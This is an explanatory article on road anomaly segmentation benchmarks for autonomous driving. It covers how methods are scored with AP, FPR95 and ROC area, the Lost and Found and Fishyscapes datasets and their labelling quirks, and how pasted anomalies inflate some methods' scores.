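# Road anomaly segmentation benchmarks and what their results revealed

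## What road anomaly segmentation is and how it is scored

Road anomaly segmentation is the task of finding every pixel in a car's camera image that belongs to an anomaly, which is an object the car's vision software has no category for. Examples include a crate that has fallen off a lorry and a cow standing in the lane. Since 2016, researchers have measured how well software finds anomalies by publishing a series of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of street images with the anomalies marked by hand.

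### A fixed list of classes

Road anomaly segmentation exists because ordinary street-scene software uses closed-set semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. In driving research the list usually comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. According to *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016), annotators outlined everything in 5,000 of the dataset's images using 30 classes, which took more than an hour and a half per image. The benchmark leaves out the rare classes and keeps 19. Eight are people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, truck, bus and train), six are built things (building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign and traffic light), and the other five are road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky.

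Cityscapes puts anything that fits none of its annotation classes in a group called "void", and both training and scoring skip void pixels. One void label, "dynamic", covers movable things such as wheeled bins, buggies, luggage, animals, chairs and tables, many of which might end up in the road. The official class list in Cityscapes' *dataset overview* also marks caravans, trailers and guard rails as void for evaluation. A person on horseback is labelled "rider", but the horse is void because it is an animal.

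A network with these 19 classes computes 19 numbers for each pixel, one per class. A function called softmax turns them into positive values that sum to one, and the network picks the class with the largest value. It has no output for "none of these", so it has to label a crate as a car, a wall, a piece of road or something else on the list. The softmax values don't reliably show when the label is a poor fit, because softmax only compares the classes with one another. If the number for "person" is 6 and the other eighteen are all 0, softmax gives "person" 96%, whether the pixel shows a pedestrian or a striped animal. Training does not correct this, because it penalises wrong labels on known objects and ignores unknown ones.

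*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) opens with an example of this failure, in which a leading segmentation network of the time labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence. The problem persists. *AD4AD* (2026), a benchmarking paper on anomaly detection for driving, reports that most camera-based methods still start from a closed-set network, typically one with the 19 Cityscapes classes.

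An anomaly is an object that fits none of the classes in the training data. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) don't count an unusual appearance as an anomaly, so a car in a colour absent from the training images is still a car. They acknowledge that the boundary is sometimes unclear, as with whether a rickshaw counts as a car, and that void objects are an awkward case because they appear in the training images without being assigned a class. Partly for this reason, their benchmark has a second track for obstacles, meaning any object on the drivable road, whether or not its class is known.

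### From a score to a mask

A method for this task gives each pixel an anomaly score, which is higher where an anomaly is more likely. The simplest method uses the closed-set network unchanged and scores each pixel as one minus its largest softmax value. The invented pixel above scores only 0.04, so this method misses it. Other methods measure how far a pixel's internal features lie from those of every known class, or train the network on examples of unknown things.

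Producing a mask requires choosing a threshold, above which pixels count as anomalous. A lower threshold catches more of an anomalous object, such as a crate, but also flags more of the harmless road. Blum and colleagues adopted this test because annotators can mark where the crate is but not how uncertain a network should be about each pixel.

Annotators can also exclude pixels from scoring by labeling them void, as in Cityscapes. In the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the void pixels are things like mountains, water in the background and street lights, which are outside the 19 classes but are not the kind of object the task is meant to find. In the obstacle track, everything off the road is void.

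### Precision, recall, AP and FPR95

Each pixel that counts falls into one of four groups once the threshold is in place. True positives (TP) are anomalous pixels that the method flags, and false negatives (FN) are those that it misses. False positives (FP) are normal pixels that it flags by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are the normal pixels that it leaves alone. Three ratios follow:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous
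- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalous pixels that the method flags
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal pixels that it flags

In an invented example, an image has 1,000 pixels, 10 of them on a crate and 990 normal. Ranked from highest to lowest anomaly score, they are 5 pixels of a manhole cover, 5 of the crate, 15 of a puddle, 4 more of the crate, 79 assorted normal pixels, the last crate pixel, which lies in shadow, and the remaining 891 normal pixels. Three possible thresholds give the following results.

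| Threshold | Pixels flagged | Crate pixels among them | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 29 | 9 | 31% | 90% | 2% |
| Loose | 109 | 10 | 9% | 100% | 10% |

The table doesn't show which row is right. When SegmentMeIfYouCan needs a mask and competitors have not supplied one, its software uses the threshold with the best F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On the invented image, that is the strict row, which misses half the crate. The software needs the correct answers to find this threshold, and a car on the road doesn't have them.

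Average precision (AP) avoids the choice by running through all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and many papers call it AuPRC. In its usual step form, with P for precision and R for recall at the n-th threshold:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

The crate has ten pixels and each adds a tenth to recall, so AP is the unweighted mean of the precision at each pixel: 1/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9, 5/10, 6/26, 7/27, 8/28, 9/29 and 10/109. The mean is 0.295, which benchmark tables list as a percentage, 29.5.

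The other standard measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%, and lower is better. Blum and colleagues added it because false positives at high recall matter for safety. In this example, reaching 95% recall means detecting all ten anomalous pixels, so the one shadowed pixel sets the threshold and FPR95 is 99/990, or 10%. Both measures were still the primary ones in 2026, for instance in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026), which is about running a leading method fast enough for a vehicle.

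Benchmarks often also report the mean intersection over union (mIoU) on ordinary Cityscapes images. This is TP / (TP + FP + FN), computed for each known class and then averaged over the classes. It is meant to show whether a method has become better at detecting anomalies by becoming worse at segmenting roads and pedestrians.

### What AP depends on besides the method

A method that assigns scores at random flags anomalous and normal pixels in proportion to their numbers, so its precision at any threshold, and therefore its AP, equals the share of pixels that are anomalous. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives this baseline as P / (P + N), where P is the number of positives (here, anomalous pixels) and N is the number of negatives. The baseline on the invented image is 1%, well below the AP of 29.5%.

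The baseline AP, which is what random scoring would achieve, differs greatly between test sets. Chan and colleagues report that anomalies cover 13.83% of all pixels in RoadAnomaly21, the test set of their anomaly track, and normal pixels cover 82.17%, so random scoring would give an AP of about 14%. In RoadObstacle21, the test set of their obstacle track, the shares are 0.12% and 39.08%, so random scoring would give about 0.3%. An AP of 15% is therefore barely above chance on the first set and about fifty times chance on the second.

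Dividing AP by the baseline does not make scores comparable across benchmarks, because AP changes with the share of anomalous pixels even when the method is equally good. If the invented crate were ten times larger, with its 100 pixels spread through the ranking in the same proportions, the false positive rates and FPR95 would stay the same, but AP would rise from 29.5 to 74.4. A high AP on a set with large anomalies therefore partly reflects their size, and AP values from two benchmarks should not share a column as if they measured the same quantity.

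Void pixels also affect the score, since excluding them changes both the share of anomalies and the number of normal pixels that could cause false alarms. In the test set of Lost and Found, the oldest of these benchmarks, only about 15% of the pixels are scored, as either anomaly or road. De Martino and colleagues scored one model on it in the standard way and then again with everything off the road counted as normal, and AP fell from high to little better than chance. They describe all the usual benchmarks as scoring only the road region, which is true of Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21 but not of RoadAnomaly21 or Fishyscapes, where buildings and trees count. Still, their experiment suggests that a high AP on a road-only benchmark may not hold when the rest of the image is scored.

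### The quarrel over ROC area

Much machine learning research instead summarises a detector by the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. This area equals the probability that a randomly drawn anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly drawn normal one. A random method gets 0.5 whatever the share of anomalous pixels, and the invented method gets 0.98.

That figure overstates how well the method performs. At the middle threshold, the method wrongly flags 20 of the 990 normal pixels, a false positive rate of 2%, yet those 20 make up more than two thirds of all the pixels it flags. Saito and Rehmsmeier show the same effect with 20 data points. Their classifier has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 on both a balanced and an unbalanced sample, so ROC analysis shows no difference, but its precision is 0.6 on the balanced sample and 0.33 on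 the unbalanced one. Blum and colleagues therefore rejected ROC measures as unsuitable and ranked methods by AP, and Chan and colleagues also made AP their main pixel measure.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the usual justification is wrong. They prove that ROC area equals one minus the false positive rate averaged over thresholds set at the positive examples' scores. AP has the same form, except that it divides each false positive rate by the share of all examples flagged at that threshold and multiplies the average by the fixed share of negatives. AP therefore gives mistakes more weight the nearer they are to the top of the ranking. They conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter for the intended use rather than on how rare the positives are.

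The invented image shows this. Moving the 5 manhole pixels to the bottom of the ranking raises AP from 29.5 to 64.2 but lowers FPR95 only from 10% to 9.5%. Starting again from the original ranking, moving the shadowed crate pixel up to join the four above it raises AP only to 31.9 but lowers FPR95 to 2%. The second change also improves ROC area more than the first.

McDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on medical and social data, but their algebra also applies to images. It weakens the case for choosing AP simply because anomalies are rare. If missing a crate is worse than braking for a manhole cover, the low end of the ranking should get more weight than AP gives it. FPR95 adds some of that weight, but only at one point on the curve. ROC area is still a poor headline number for roads, because its values cluster near 1 and are easy to misread.

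All these measures count pixels, so one large animal can outweigh dozens of small objects. Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions.

### The benchmarks by date

Anomalies are rare in ordinary driving footage, so the makers of test sets have to find or create them. Some put objects on a road and film them, and others collect photographs from the web. Pasting cut-out objects into street images and simulating whole scenes are cheaper. The last method, class exclusion, removes every image containing a chosen class, such as motorcycles, from the training part of a labelled dataset and treats that class as an anomaly in the test.

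Whether the test labels are public also matters. Blum and colleagues point out that if the anomalies are known, nobody can tell a general method from a classifier that has learned those particular objects. They therefore kept their test sets hidden and added a third set, Fishyscapes Web, with new objects from the internet every three months.

Most of the figures below come from *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 16 datasets. Counts of the test frames in the Lost and Found dataset differ: *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) gives 1,068, whereas Chan and colleagues and de Martino and colleagues count 1,203. For their review, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) chose two widely used tests, RoadObstacle21 and a filtered version of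 Lost and Found.

Newer datasets continue to appear. *ClimaOoD* (2025) mentions ComsAmy, which covers more kinds of weather but has only 468 images, and *DriveOSS* (2026) extends the task to three dimensions.

| Year | Test set | Source of the anomalies | Test images | Test labels hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Lost and Found | Objects on real roads, filmed | 1,203 (1,068 in the original paper) | No |
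| 2019 | Fishyscapes Static | Cut-outs on Cityscapes images | 1,000 | Yes |
| 2019 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Part of Lost and Found, with new labels | 275 | Yes |
| 2019 | StreetHazards | Simulation | 1,500 | No |
| 2019 | BDD-Anomaly | Class exclusion (motorcycle, train, bicycle) | 810 | No |
| 2020 | Vistas-NP | Class exclusion (all human classes) | 11,167 | No |
| 2021 | RoadAnomaly21 | Photographs from the web | 100 | Yes |
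| 2021 | RoadObstacle21 | Objects on real roads, filmed | 327 | Yes |
| 2022 | Street Obstacle Sequences | Objects on real roads, filmed | 1,129 | No |
| 2022 | CARLA-WildLife | Simulation | 1,210 | No |

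## Lost and Found and its staged obstacles

Pinggera and colleagues, most of them at the German car maker Daimler, built Lost and Found to test a stereo camera method, not a segmentation network. The method was meant to help a car spot small objects in its path, such as a pallet, a tyre or a football. They cite about 150 deaths in the United States in 2011 in accidents involving lost cargo, and a 2004 report of 25,000 crashes a year due to road debris. They knew of no public dataset on the problem, so they put objects on the road and filmed them from a car.

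### Thirteen street scenes

The recordings come from the area around Stuttgart, mostly from small streets in housing areas, industrial estates and large car parks. The 112 video sequences cover 13 street scenes, chosen because bumpy road profiles, distant objects, varied surfaces and strong changes of light make them difficult. Annotators labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all, outlining the obstacles precisely and the drivable road only coarsely. Each frame is a pair of images from two cameras 21 cm apart. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, the download also includes precomputed depth information.

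| Part | Sequences | Labelled frames | Locations | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 51 | 1,036 | 8 | 28 |
| Test | 61 | 1,068 | 5, all new | 35, of which 9 new |

Pinggera and colleagues report 37 obstacle types, 28 in the training set and 9 that appear only in the test set. The other 26 test objects also appear in the training set, so about three quarters of the test objects are not new to a method trained on that set, though all of the test streets are. Objects lower than 5 cm, such as a flat piece of wood, count as non-hazardous and are left out of the results.

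Counts vary in other sources. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, repeats the figure of 37, but Bogdoll and colleagues give 42 and list humans and "random non-hazards" among the categories. Chan and colleagues find only 9 types in the test set, where the original paper has 35 objects. They probably grouped similar objects, since their count drops only to 7 when they exclude children and bicycles. They also count 13 scenes in the test set alone, compared with five locations in the original table.

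The frame counts are also inconsistent. *Real-time Fusion Network for RGB-D Semantic Segmentation Incorporating Unexpected Obstacle Detection* (2020), which trains a network on colour and depth images together, lists 814 training and 1,200 validation frames, or 2,014 in all. Two papers that report scores on Lost and Found may therefore have used different splits.

### Comparing two surfaces patch by patch

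A point appears at slightly different horizontal positions in images from two side-by-side cameras. This shift, called the disparity, equals the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the distance to the point. In Lost and Found, the focal length is 2,300 pixels and the gap is 21 cm, so a point 20 m away shifts by about 24 pixels and a point 50 m away by about 10.

An upright object has nearly the same disparity from bottom to top, whereas the road's disparity shrinks towards the top of the image because the road gets farther away. With the cameras at an illustrative height of 1.2 m above the road, a 5 cm block 20 m away would be about 6 pixels tall, and the disparity at its top edge would differ from that of the road behind it by about one pixel. At 40 m, the block would be 3 pixels tall and the difference would be half a pixel.

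Many earlier methods first compute a disparity map of the whole image and then look for points that stick out of the road. At long range, noise in the map easily hides a difference of half a pixel. Pinggera and colleagues run their test on the images themselves, one small patch at a time:

1. Assume that the patch shows free space, meaning a surface tilted at most 25° from level.
2. Use that surface to predict where each pixel of the patch should appear in the right-hand image, and add up the squared differences in brightness. Adjust the surface until the sum is as small as it can be.
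3. Do the same on the assumption that the patch shows an obstacle, meaning a surface within 45° of upright.
4. Flag an obstacle if the upright surface explains the images clearly better than the level one.

The last step is a likelihood ratio test:

ln p(images | best obstacle surface) − ln p(images | best free-space surface) > ln γ

Here p is the probability of the observed brightness values if the surface is right and any remaining differences are random camera noise. Under the paper's noise model, a smaller sum of squared differences means a higher p. Raising the threshold γ gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The method makes no decision on patches with too little texture, since a uniform grey patch matches equally well at any shift.

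The method treats each patch separately, so it needs no model of the whole road, and humps or kinks in the road do not disrupt it. It requires a lot of computation, but a faster version assumes that surfaces never tilt sideways, which leaves two numbers to adjust per surface and cuts the time per image from about 500 to 50 milliseconds on a graphics processor. A final step groups the flagged points into clusters and divides each cluster into narrow upright boxes called stixels.

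### What the 2016 tests measured

The paper reports an ROC curve over the pixels of obstacles and labelled road. Because large objects dominate that curve, Pinggera and colleagues also measure the share of each object's pixels that the boxes cover, giving every object equal weight. They plot this instance-level measure against the number of false boxes per frame, counting a box as false if more than half of it lies on labelled road.

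At three false boxes per frame, both versions of the plane test cover about 40% of an object on average, clearly better than the two older stereo methods in the comparison. One of these, the original stixel method, relies on an estimate of the overall road surface. That estimate failed so badly on the uneven test roads that the method's results are off the plot.

According to the abstract, the method can detect obstacles 5 cm high at a distance of 20 m with few false positives. The paper's curves don't show how often it does so, because they pool objects of all heights and distances. In one of the example scenes, every method missed a square timber because it lies so low. Three false boxes in every frame would be far too many for a car that brakes for each one, although the scenes are deliberately hard.

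### Adding a neural network

*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, December 2016), a follow-up by five of the same six authors, started from a weakness of the stereo test. The test needs an obstacle to have a certain height in pixels, which limits its range to less than 40 m for the smallest obstacles. A neural network can also use context, since lost cargo of any shape is nearly always a small object surrounded by road.

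Their network sorts pixels into free space, unexpected obstacle and background. Background includes cars and pedestrians, which they leave to the car's other software. They trained the network on Lost and Found together with Cityscapes, and gave extra weight to the rare obstacle pixels. Unlike the networks in most work on anomalies, it was trained on real examples of lost cargo. The paper gives a single detection rate for all test objects, so readers can't tell how well the network detected the nine new ones.

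The fusion step takes every box that either method proposes and gives it three confidence values between 0 and 1: u from the network, s from the plane test and d from a simple check on the disparity map. With π for the prior probability that a box is an obstacle, the combined confidence is:

p = π·u·s·d / (π·u·s·d + (1 − π)(1 − u)(1 − s)(1 − d))

The formula treats the three values as independent evidence, although two of them come from the same pair of images and the plane test uses the disparity map as its starting guess. Ramos and colleagues think the independence assumption is acceptable because the map serves only as a rough initial value.

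The prior probability of an obstacle, π, was set to 0.5 to favour detecting obstacles, although the statistics of Lost and Found suggest less than 0.01. With invented values of 0.9 for the network, 0.5 (neutral) for the plane test and 0.6 for the disparity check, a box gets a confidence of 93% if π is 0.5 and 12% if π is 0.01. The main results count a box as an obstacle at 70% confidence or more.

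| Method | Objects detected | False boxes per frame | Frames with a false box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stixel method | 17.7% | 41.6 | 60.0% |
| Plane test (stereo only) | 55.4% | 0.57 | 28.0% |
| Network only | 73.8% | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| Both must agree | 42.1% | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Either is enough | 84.1% | 0.67 | 30.4% |
| Fusion by the formula | 82.8% | 0.50 | 24.4% |

Ramos and colleagues emphasise that fusion detects about 50% more objects than the plane test, with 13% fewer false boxes. Compared with the network alone, fusion adds nine percentage points of detection but produces nearly five times as many false boxes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the car does with a false box, and the paper suggests keeping all candidates and sorting them out in later processing.

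Fusion detects more than 90% of objects up to 50 m away. These rates are not comparable with the earlier paper's 0.4, because the rules are looser. An object counts as detected if a single box matches it, which Ramos and colleagues admit is optimistic. They also ignore false boxes within 10 pixels of a real obstacle, which alone reduces the plane test's false boxes from about five per frame to about 0.5.

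They say that the system gives one false positive every 2 km in practice, and that its results look worse on the dataset because the dataset collects rare difficulties such as unusual drawings on the road. That is plausible, but they don't describe the drives behind the figure.

In one example scene from Ramos and colleagues, a small child rides a toy car. The network only partly detects the child because its background class includes people and vehicles, but the plane test finds an upright object, and fusing the two results recovers the child. They also noticed that pedestrians in Lost and Found often carry the background label, which caused a different problem for later users of the dataset.

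### Children, bicycles and repeated frames

Lost and Found is an obstacle detection dataset, so it reasonably labels children and bicycles in the road as hazards. These labels cause problems when researchers use the dataset to test anomaly detection. A network trained on the Cityscapes classes should recognise a child as a person and a bicycle as a bicycle, and give both low anomaly scores, but the benchmark then counts them as missed hazards. Chan and colleagues also call the labels inconsistent, since children are anomalies while other people are not, and they found several clear labelling mistakes.

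The coarse road outline is another limitation, because methods are not penalized for false alarms on house fronts and parked cars. Blum and colleagues also point out that a crate is easier to tell from asphalt than from a building. For Fishyscapes, they labelled the rest of the image and dropped the sequences with children and bikes.

The images are also repetitive. A car approaching a crate films it many times, and even frames taken ten apart may look much alike. Chan and colleagues show test images of the same obstacles on the same street at nearly the same distance. The 1,203 images in their copy of the test set contain 1,864 separate obstacle regions, but these show a small number of objects many times.

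The LostAndFound test-NoKnown subset addresses the labeling problem by leaving out every image with children, bicycles or invalid annotations. It keeps 1,043 of the 1,203 images and 1,709 of the 1,864 regions. Anomaly methods can run on it unchanged because none of the remaining obstacles belongs to a Cityscapes class. Filtering doesn't solve the other two problems, as the images still have only road and obstacle labels and come in long sequences.

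Scores on NoKnown are fairly high. The plain softmax score reaches an AP of 30.1, compared with about 0.8 for random scoring, and the best method reaches 83.0. Chan and colleagues attribute the good results of simple methods to the roads. Lost and Found has the same camera setup as Cityscapes and much the same smooth German asphalt, so a method that flags anything unlike Cityscapes flags little besides the obstacles.

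### New roads from Lausanne

Lis, Honari and colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne had already acted on this suspicion in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), recording their own obstacles on a wider range of road surfaces. Their Road Obstacles dataset has 160 labelled frames from seven scenes, 105 in daylight and 55 in snowfall. The labels mark each obstacle and roughly outline the drivable area, and only that area counts for the score. Holes in an object, such as the gap under a basket's handle, don't count.

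Lis and colleagues made the dataset to test a method that erases the road piece by piece. Image-filling software blanks out a square of 200 by 200 pixels and fills it in from its surroundings, which usually yields plain road. The squares overlap heavily, so at least one is likely to cover an obstacle completely. A second network then compares the original with the filled-in picture and marks only the differences that matter, since the filling is imperfect and also alters road markings and cracks. To train this network, they pasted small Cityscapes objects, such as people and traffic signs, onto Cityscapes roads.

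The table gives AP for four of the compared methods. The last column gives scores on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, counting only the road.

| Method | Road Obstacles, daylight | Road Obstacles, snowfall | Fishyscapes Lost & Found, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing and comparing, true road outline given | 85.4 | 54.6 | 91.3 |
| Network trained on pasted unknown objects | 70.8 | 0.7 | 53.1 |
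| Softmax entropy (how evenly the class probabilities spread) | 26.2 | 2.9 | 27.5 |
| Embedding density (how unusual the internal features are) | 2.3 | 0.9 | 71.7 |

The bottom row is the most informative. Embedding density, which Blum and colleagues proposed with Fishyscapes, is the second best of the four methods on Lost and Found. On the new roads it is nearly useless because it treats an unfamiliar road surface as an anomaly. A single test set with familiar asphalt did not reveal this weakness. In snow, every method in the table fails except the one from EPFL, which loses about a third of its score.

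Lis and colleagues created both the winning method and the new dataset, so the method's lead on that dataset deserves some caution. However, the Fishyscapes organisers ran the comparison on their own hidden test set, and the method led there too.

The method's accuracy seems to come mostly from training on pasted obstacles, and less from the erasing. When Lis and colleagues gave the comparing network two copies of the original image instead of the original and a filled-in version, AP on the daylight scenes fell only from 84.7 to 81.9. When they removed the comparing network and used the raw difference between the original and filled-in images, AP fell to 15.3.

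The method also depends on knowing where the road is. The 84.7 comes from a version that takes the drivable area from an ordinary segmentation network. On the Fishyscapes test set, this version has an AP of 84.8 but an FPR95 of 99.1%, compared with 1.0% when it is given the true road outline. The segmentation network missed parts of the road, and the method never looked for obstacles there, so it could not reach 95% recall without flagging almost everything. Lis and colleagues reply that a car only drives where it sees road, so an obstacle elsewhere poses no risk of collision. This holds as long as the predicted road stays the same while the car approaches. If the network misses a shadowed strip of road at 40 m and detects it only at 15 m, the method cannot detect an obstacle on that strip until then.

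Chan and colleagues built RoadObstacle21 from 105 images in Lis and colleagues' dataset and 222 of their own. That dataset also has 105 daylight frames. Lis and colleagues had announced its public release, so the supposedly hidden labels for about a third of RoadObstacle21's test images may have been publicly available.

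## Fishyscapes and the gap between pasted and real anomalies

Fishyscapes addresses two drawbacks of Lost and Found, that its labels cover only the road and that they are public. Blum and colleagues opened the benchmark to other researchers in August 2019. It tests each method on objects pasted into street photographs and on real obstacles. Many methods that find the pasted objects do much worse on the real ones.

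### Three test sets

Entrants to the benchmark send the organisers a program instead of a file of results, and the organisers run it on images the entrants never see. The organisers can also run old programs on new images. Entrants must declare whether they trained on examples of unknown objects, and the organisers check this against the published paper.

| Set | Street images | Anomalies | Public validation images | Hidden test images | AP of random scoring |
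|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS Static | Cityscapes | Cut-outs from Pascal VOC | 30 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| FS Web | Cityscapes | Cut-outs from the web, new in each edition | None | New in each edition | 2.6 (March 2019) |
| FS Lost & Found | Lost and Found | Real obstacles | 100 | 275 | 0.3 |

Pascal VOC is a general collection of photographs with outlined objects. FS Static uses only twelve of its classes, all absent from the 19 Cityscapes classes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. Because Cityscapes scenes look much alike, the organisers can be fairly sure that the original pictures don't already contain objects such as cows or sofas.

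For FS Web, a script searches the internet for recently uploaded pictures with a transparent background, which need no cutting out. A person then only removes unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders or watermarks. The search keywords change between editions. Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* that a method's FS Web score counts only objects that the script found after the method entered the benchmark.

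FS Lost & Found tests methods on real images. Blum and colleagues relabelled the background, dropped the children and bicycles, thinned out the repetitive sequences, and took the validation and test images from different locations. The dataset still has little variety, with 12 scenes and 7 kinds of anomaly by Chan and colleagues' count. They attribute these counts to the validation set and give it 373 images, whereas the official data record, *Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set* (2019), gives 100. The validation and test sets have 375 images in total, so the counts may cover both.

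The labels of this set are also less secret than those of the other two. Its images and obstacle outlines come from a dataset that has been public since 2016, so only the new background labels are hidden.

### Pasting objects into a street

Fishyscapes gives each pasted object a random size and position, but places mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. It otherwise leaves the position unrestricted so that a method can't score well by learning that anomalies sit in one part of the image. It excludes objects cropped by the edge of their original photograph and objects too small to see.

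Some FS Static images also get artificial fog to prevent cheating. Without it, an entrant could store all the Cityscapes images in the program and subtract the matching one from each test image, leaving only the pasted object. Fog changes the street pixels, so the subtraction no longer works. However, the fog isn't added to the pasted object, which may stand out because it is too clear.

A cut-out can also differ from its surroundings in ways unrelated to what the object is. For FS Web, Blum and colleagues process each object to hide such differences, and they improved the process in June 2019. They don't explain every step, but the reasons are easy to infer.

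| Step | Cue that it removes | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| Soften the edge of the cut-out | A sharp outline | March 2019 |
| Match the brightness of the covered pixels | An object too bright or dark for the scene | March 2019 |
| Add colour noise | An object cleaner than the camera's own pictures | March 2019 |
| Shift the colours towards those of the street image | Bright web colours in a mostly grey street | June 2019 |
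| Add motion blur | A crisp object in a scene filmed from a moving car | June 2019 |
| Blur according to position in the image | An object in focus at the wrong distance | June 2019 |
| Add a glow | An object without the overexposure around it | June 2019 |

FS Static goes through similar steps. None of them adds shadows or changes the direction of the light, because that would take a 3D model of the object. A pasted sheep therefore casts no shadow on the road, and a network could in principle learn to detect the missing shadow.

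In January 2020 the organisers added a control. In a random share of the FS Web images, they paste a car, a person or another known object from Cityscapes instead of an anomaly. A method that reacts to pasting will flag these objects too, and they count as false alarms. The control is a good idea, but the organisers don't apply the colour shift or random placement to these objects, so it doesn't penalise methods that react to odd colours or positions.

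### Embedding density

Scores changed most between the sets for embedding density, the organisers' own method. A segmentation network turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it picks a class. Embedding density estimates how common each embedding is among those of the Cityscapes training images, and scores rare ones as anomalous.

An older way to do this is to compare each new embedding with its nearest neighbours in the training set. That means storing the training embeddings and searching through them more than 10,000 times per image. Blum and colleagues instead train a normalizing flow, which is a network that computes a reversible function g. The function turns an embedding z into a vector η = g(z) of the same length, and training adjusts it until the η of ordinary street patches follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of z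 is then

log p(z) = log p(η) + log |det(∂g/∂z)|

The last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z. The anomaly score is −log p(z), the negative log-likelihood, so an embedding unlike anything in Cityscapes gets a high score. The flow trains on about 22 million embeddings from one layer, without any examples of anomalies.

The method can also combine scores from several layers. Each layer has its own scale, so the method first subtracts the layer's average score on the training images. The minimum variant then takes the lowest of the layer scores, so a patch counts as anomalous only if it is unusual in every layer. The regression variant takes a weighted average, with weights fitted on a small validation set that contains anomalies. Neither variant changes the segmentation network, so ordinary segmentation stays as accurate as before.

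Low density means only that something is unusual, so a density-based method can flag a blurred edge, odd noise or a type of wall missing from Cityscapes as well as a crate.

### Comparing scores across the sets

The next table has results from the 2019 paper. Bayesian DeepLab runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions disagree. Dirichlet DeepLab retrains the network to give a flat output that favors no class on unknown objects. The void classifier adds "void" as an extra class. The "times chance" columns give AP divided by the AP of random scoring.

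| Method | AP, Static | AP, Lost & Found | Times chance, Static | Times chance, Lost & Found | FPR95, Static | FPR95, Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (largest probability) | 12.9 | 1.8 | 5 | 6 | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7 | 9.8 | 19 | 33 | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| Void classifier | 45.0 | 10.3 | 18 | 34 | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3 | 34.3 | 13 | 114 | 84.6% | 47.4% |
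| Nearest-neighbour density | 44.0 | 3.5 | 18 | 12 | 20.2% | 30.0% |
| Embedding density, minimum variant | 62.1 | 4.3 | 25 | 14 | 17.4% | 47.2% |

In raw AP, nearly every method collapses on the real images. Part of this is arithmetic, because anomalies cover 2.5% of the scored pixels on Static and only 0.3% on Lost & Found. Dividing by chance changes the picture a lot. Softmax is about equally good on both sets, Bayesian DeepLab looks better on the real one, and embedding density still looks worse. (The 0.3 is a rounded figure, so the Lost & Found ratios could be off by up to a fifth.)

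But the ratio flatters the set with rarer anomalies. A perfect method would reach only 40 times chance on Static and over 300 times chance on Lost & Found. A fairer question is what a method would score if it ranked pixels exactly as well on both sets and only the share of anomalies changed. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, a precision P at a share of 2.5% becomes, at 0.3%,

P′ = P / (P + 8.5 × (1 − P))

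where 8.5 is the ratio between the odds of hitting an anomalous pixel at random on the two sets. AP is an average of precisions, and because this curve bends upwards, putting AP itself into the formula gives a lower limit for the new AP.

Embedding density scored 4.3, below its lower limit of 16, so it lost more than rarity can explain. Bayesian DeepLab scored 9.8 against a limit of 10, and softmax scored 1.8 against a limit of 1.7. Rarity could account for most of the drop in these two, but the calculation can't rule out a further loss because it gives only a minimum.

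FPR95 helps here because it doesn't depend on the share of anomalies. Bayesian DeepLab's FPR95 worsens from 15.5% on pasted anomalies to 38.5% on real ones, so its apparent advantage on real images comes from the ratio. Only Dirichlet DeepLab does better on the real set by every measure in the table.

### Pasting traces

FS Web gives the best evidence on the effect of pasting, because the processing improved between the March and June 2019 editions while the street scenes and the share of anomalies stayed almost the same.

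| Method | AP, March | AP, June | FPR95, March | FPR95, June | FPR95, Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (largest probability) | 17.7 | 17.8 | 33.6% | 38.1% | 44.8% |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 52.1 | 54.7 | 15.9% | 15.3% | 38.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 50.4 | 36.5 | 13.7% | 33.1% | 30.0% |
| Embedding density, regression variant | 73.2 | 40.4 | 6.0% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| Embedding density, minimum variant | 78.9 | 41.9 | 9.3% | 47.1% | 47.2% |

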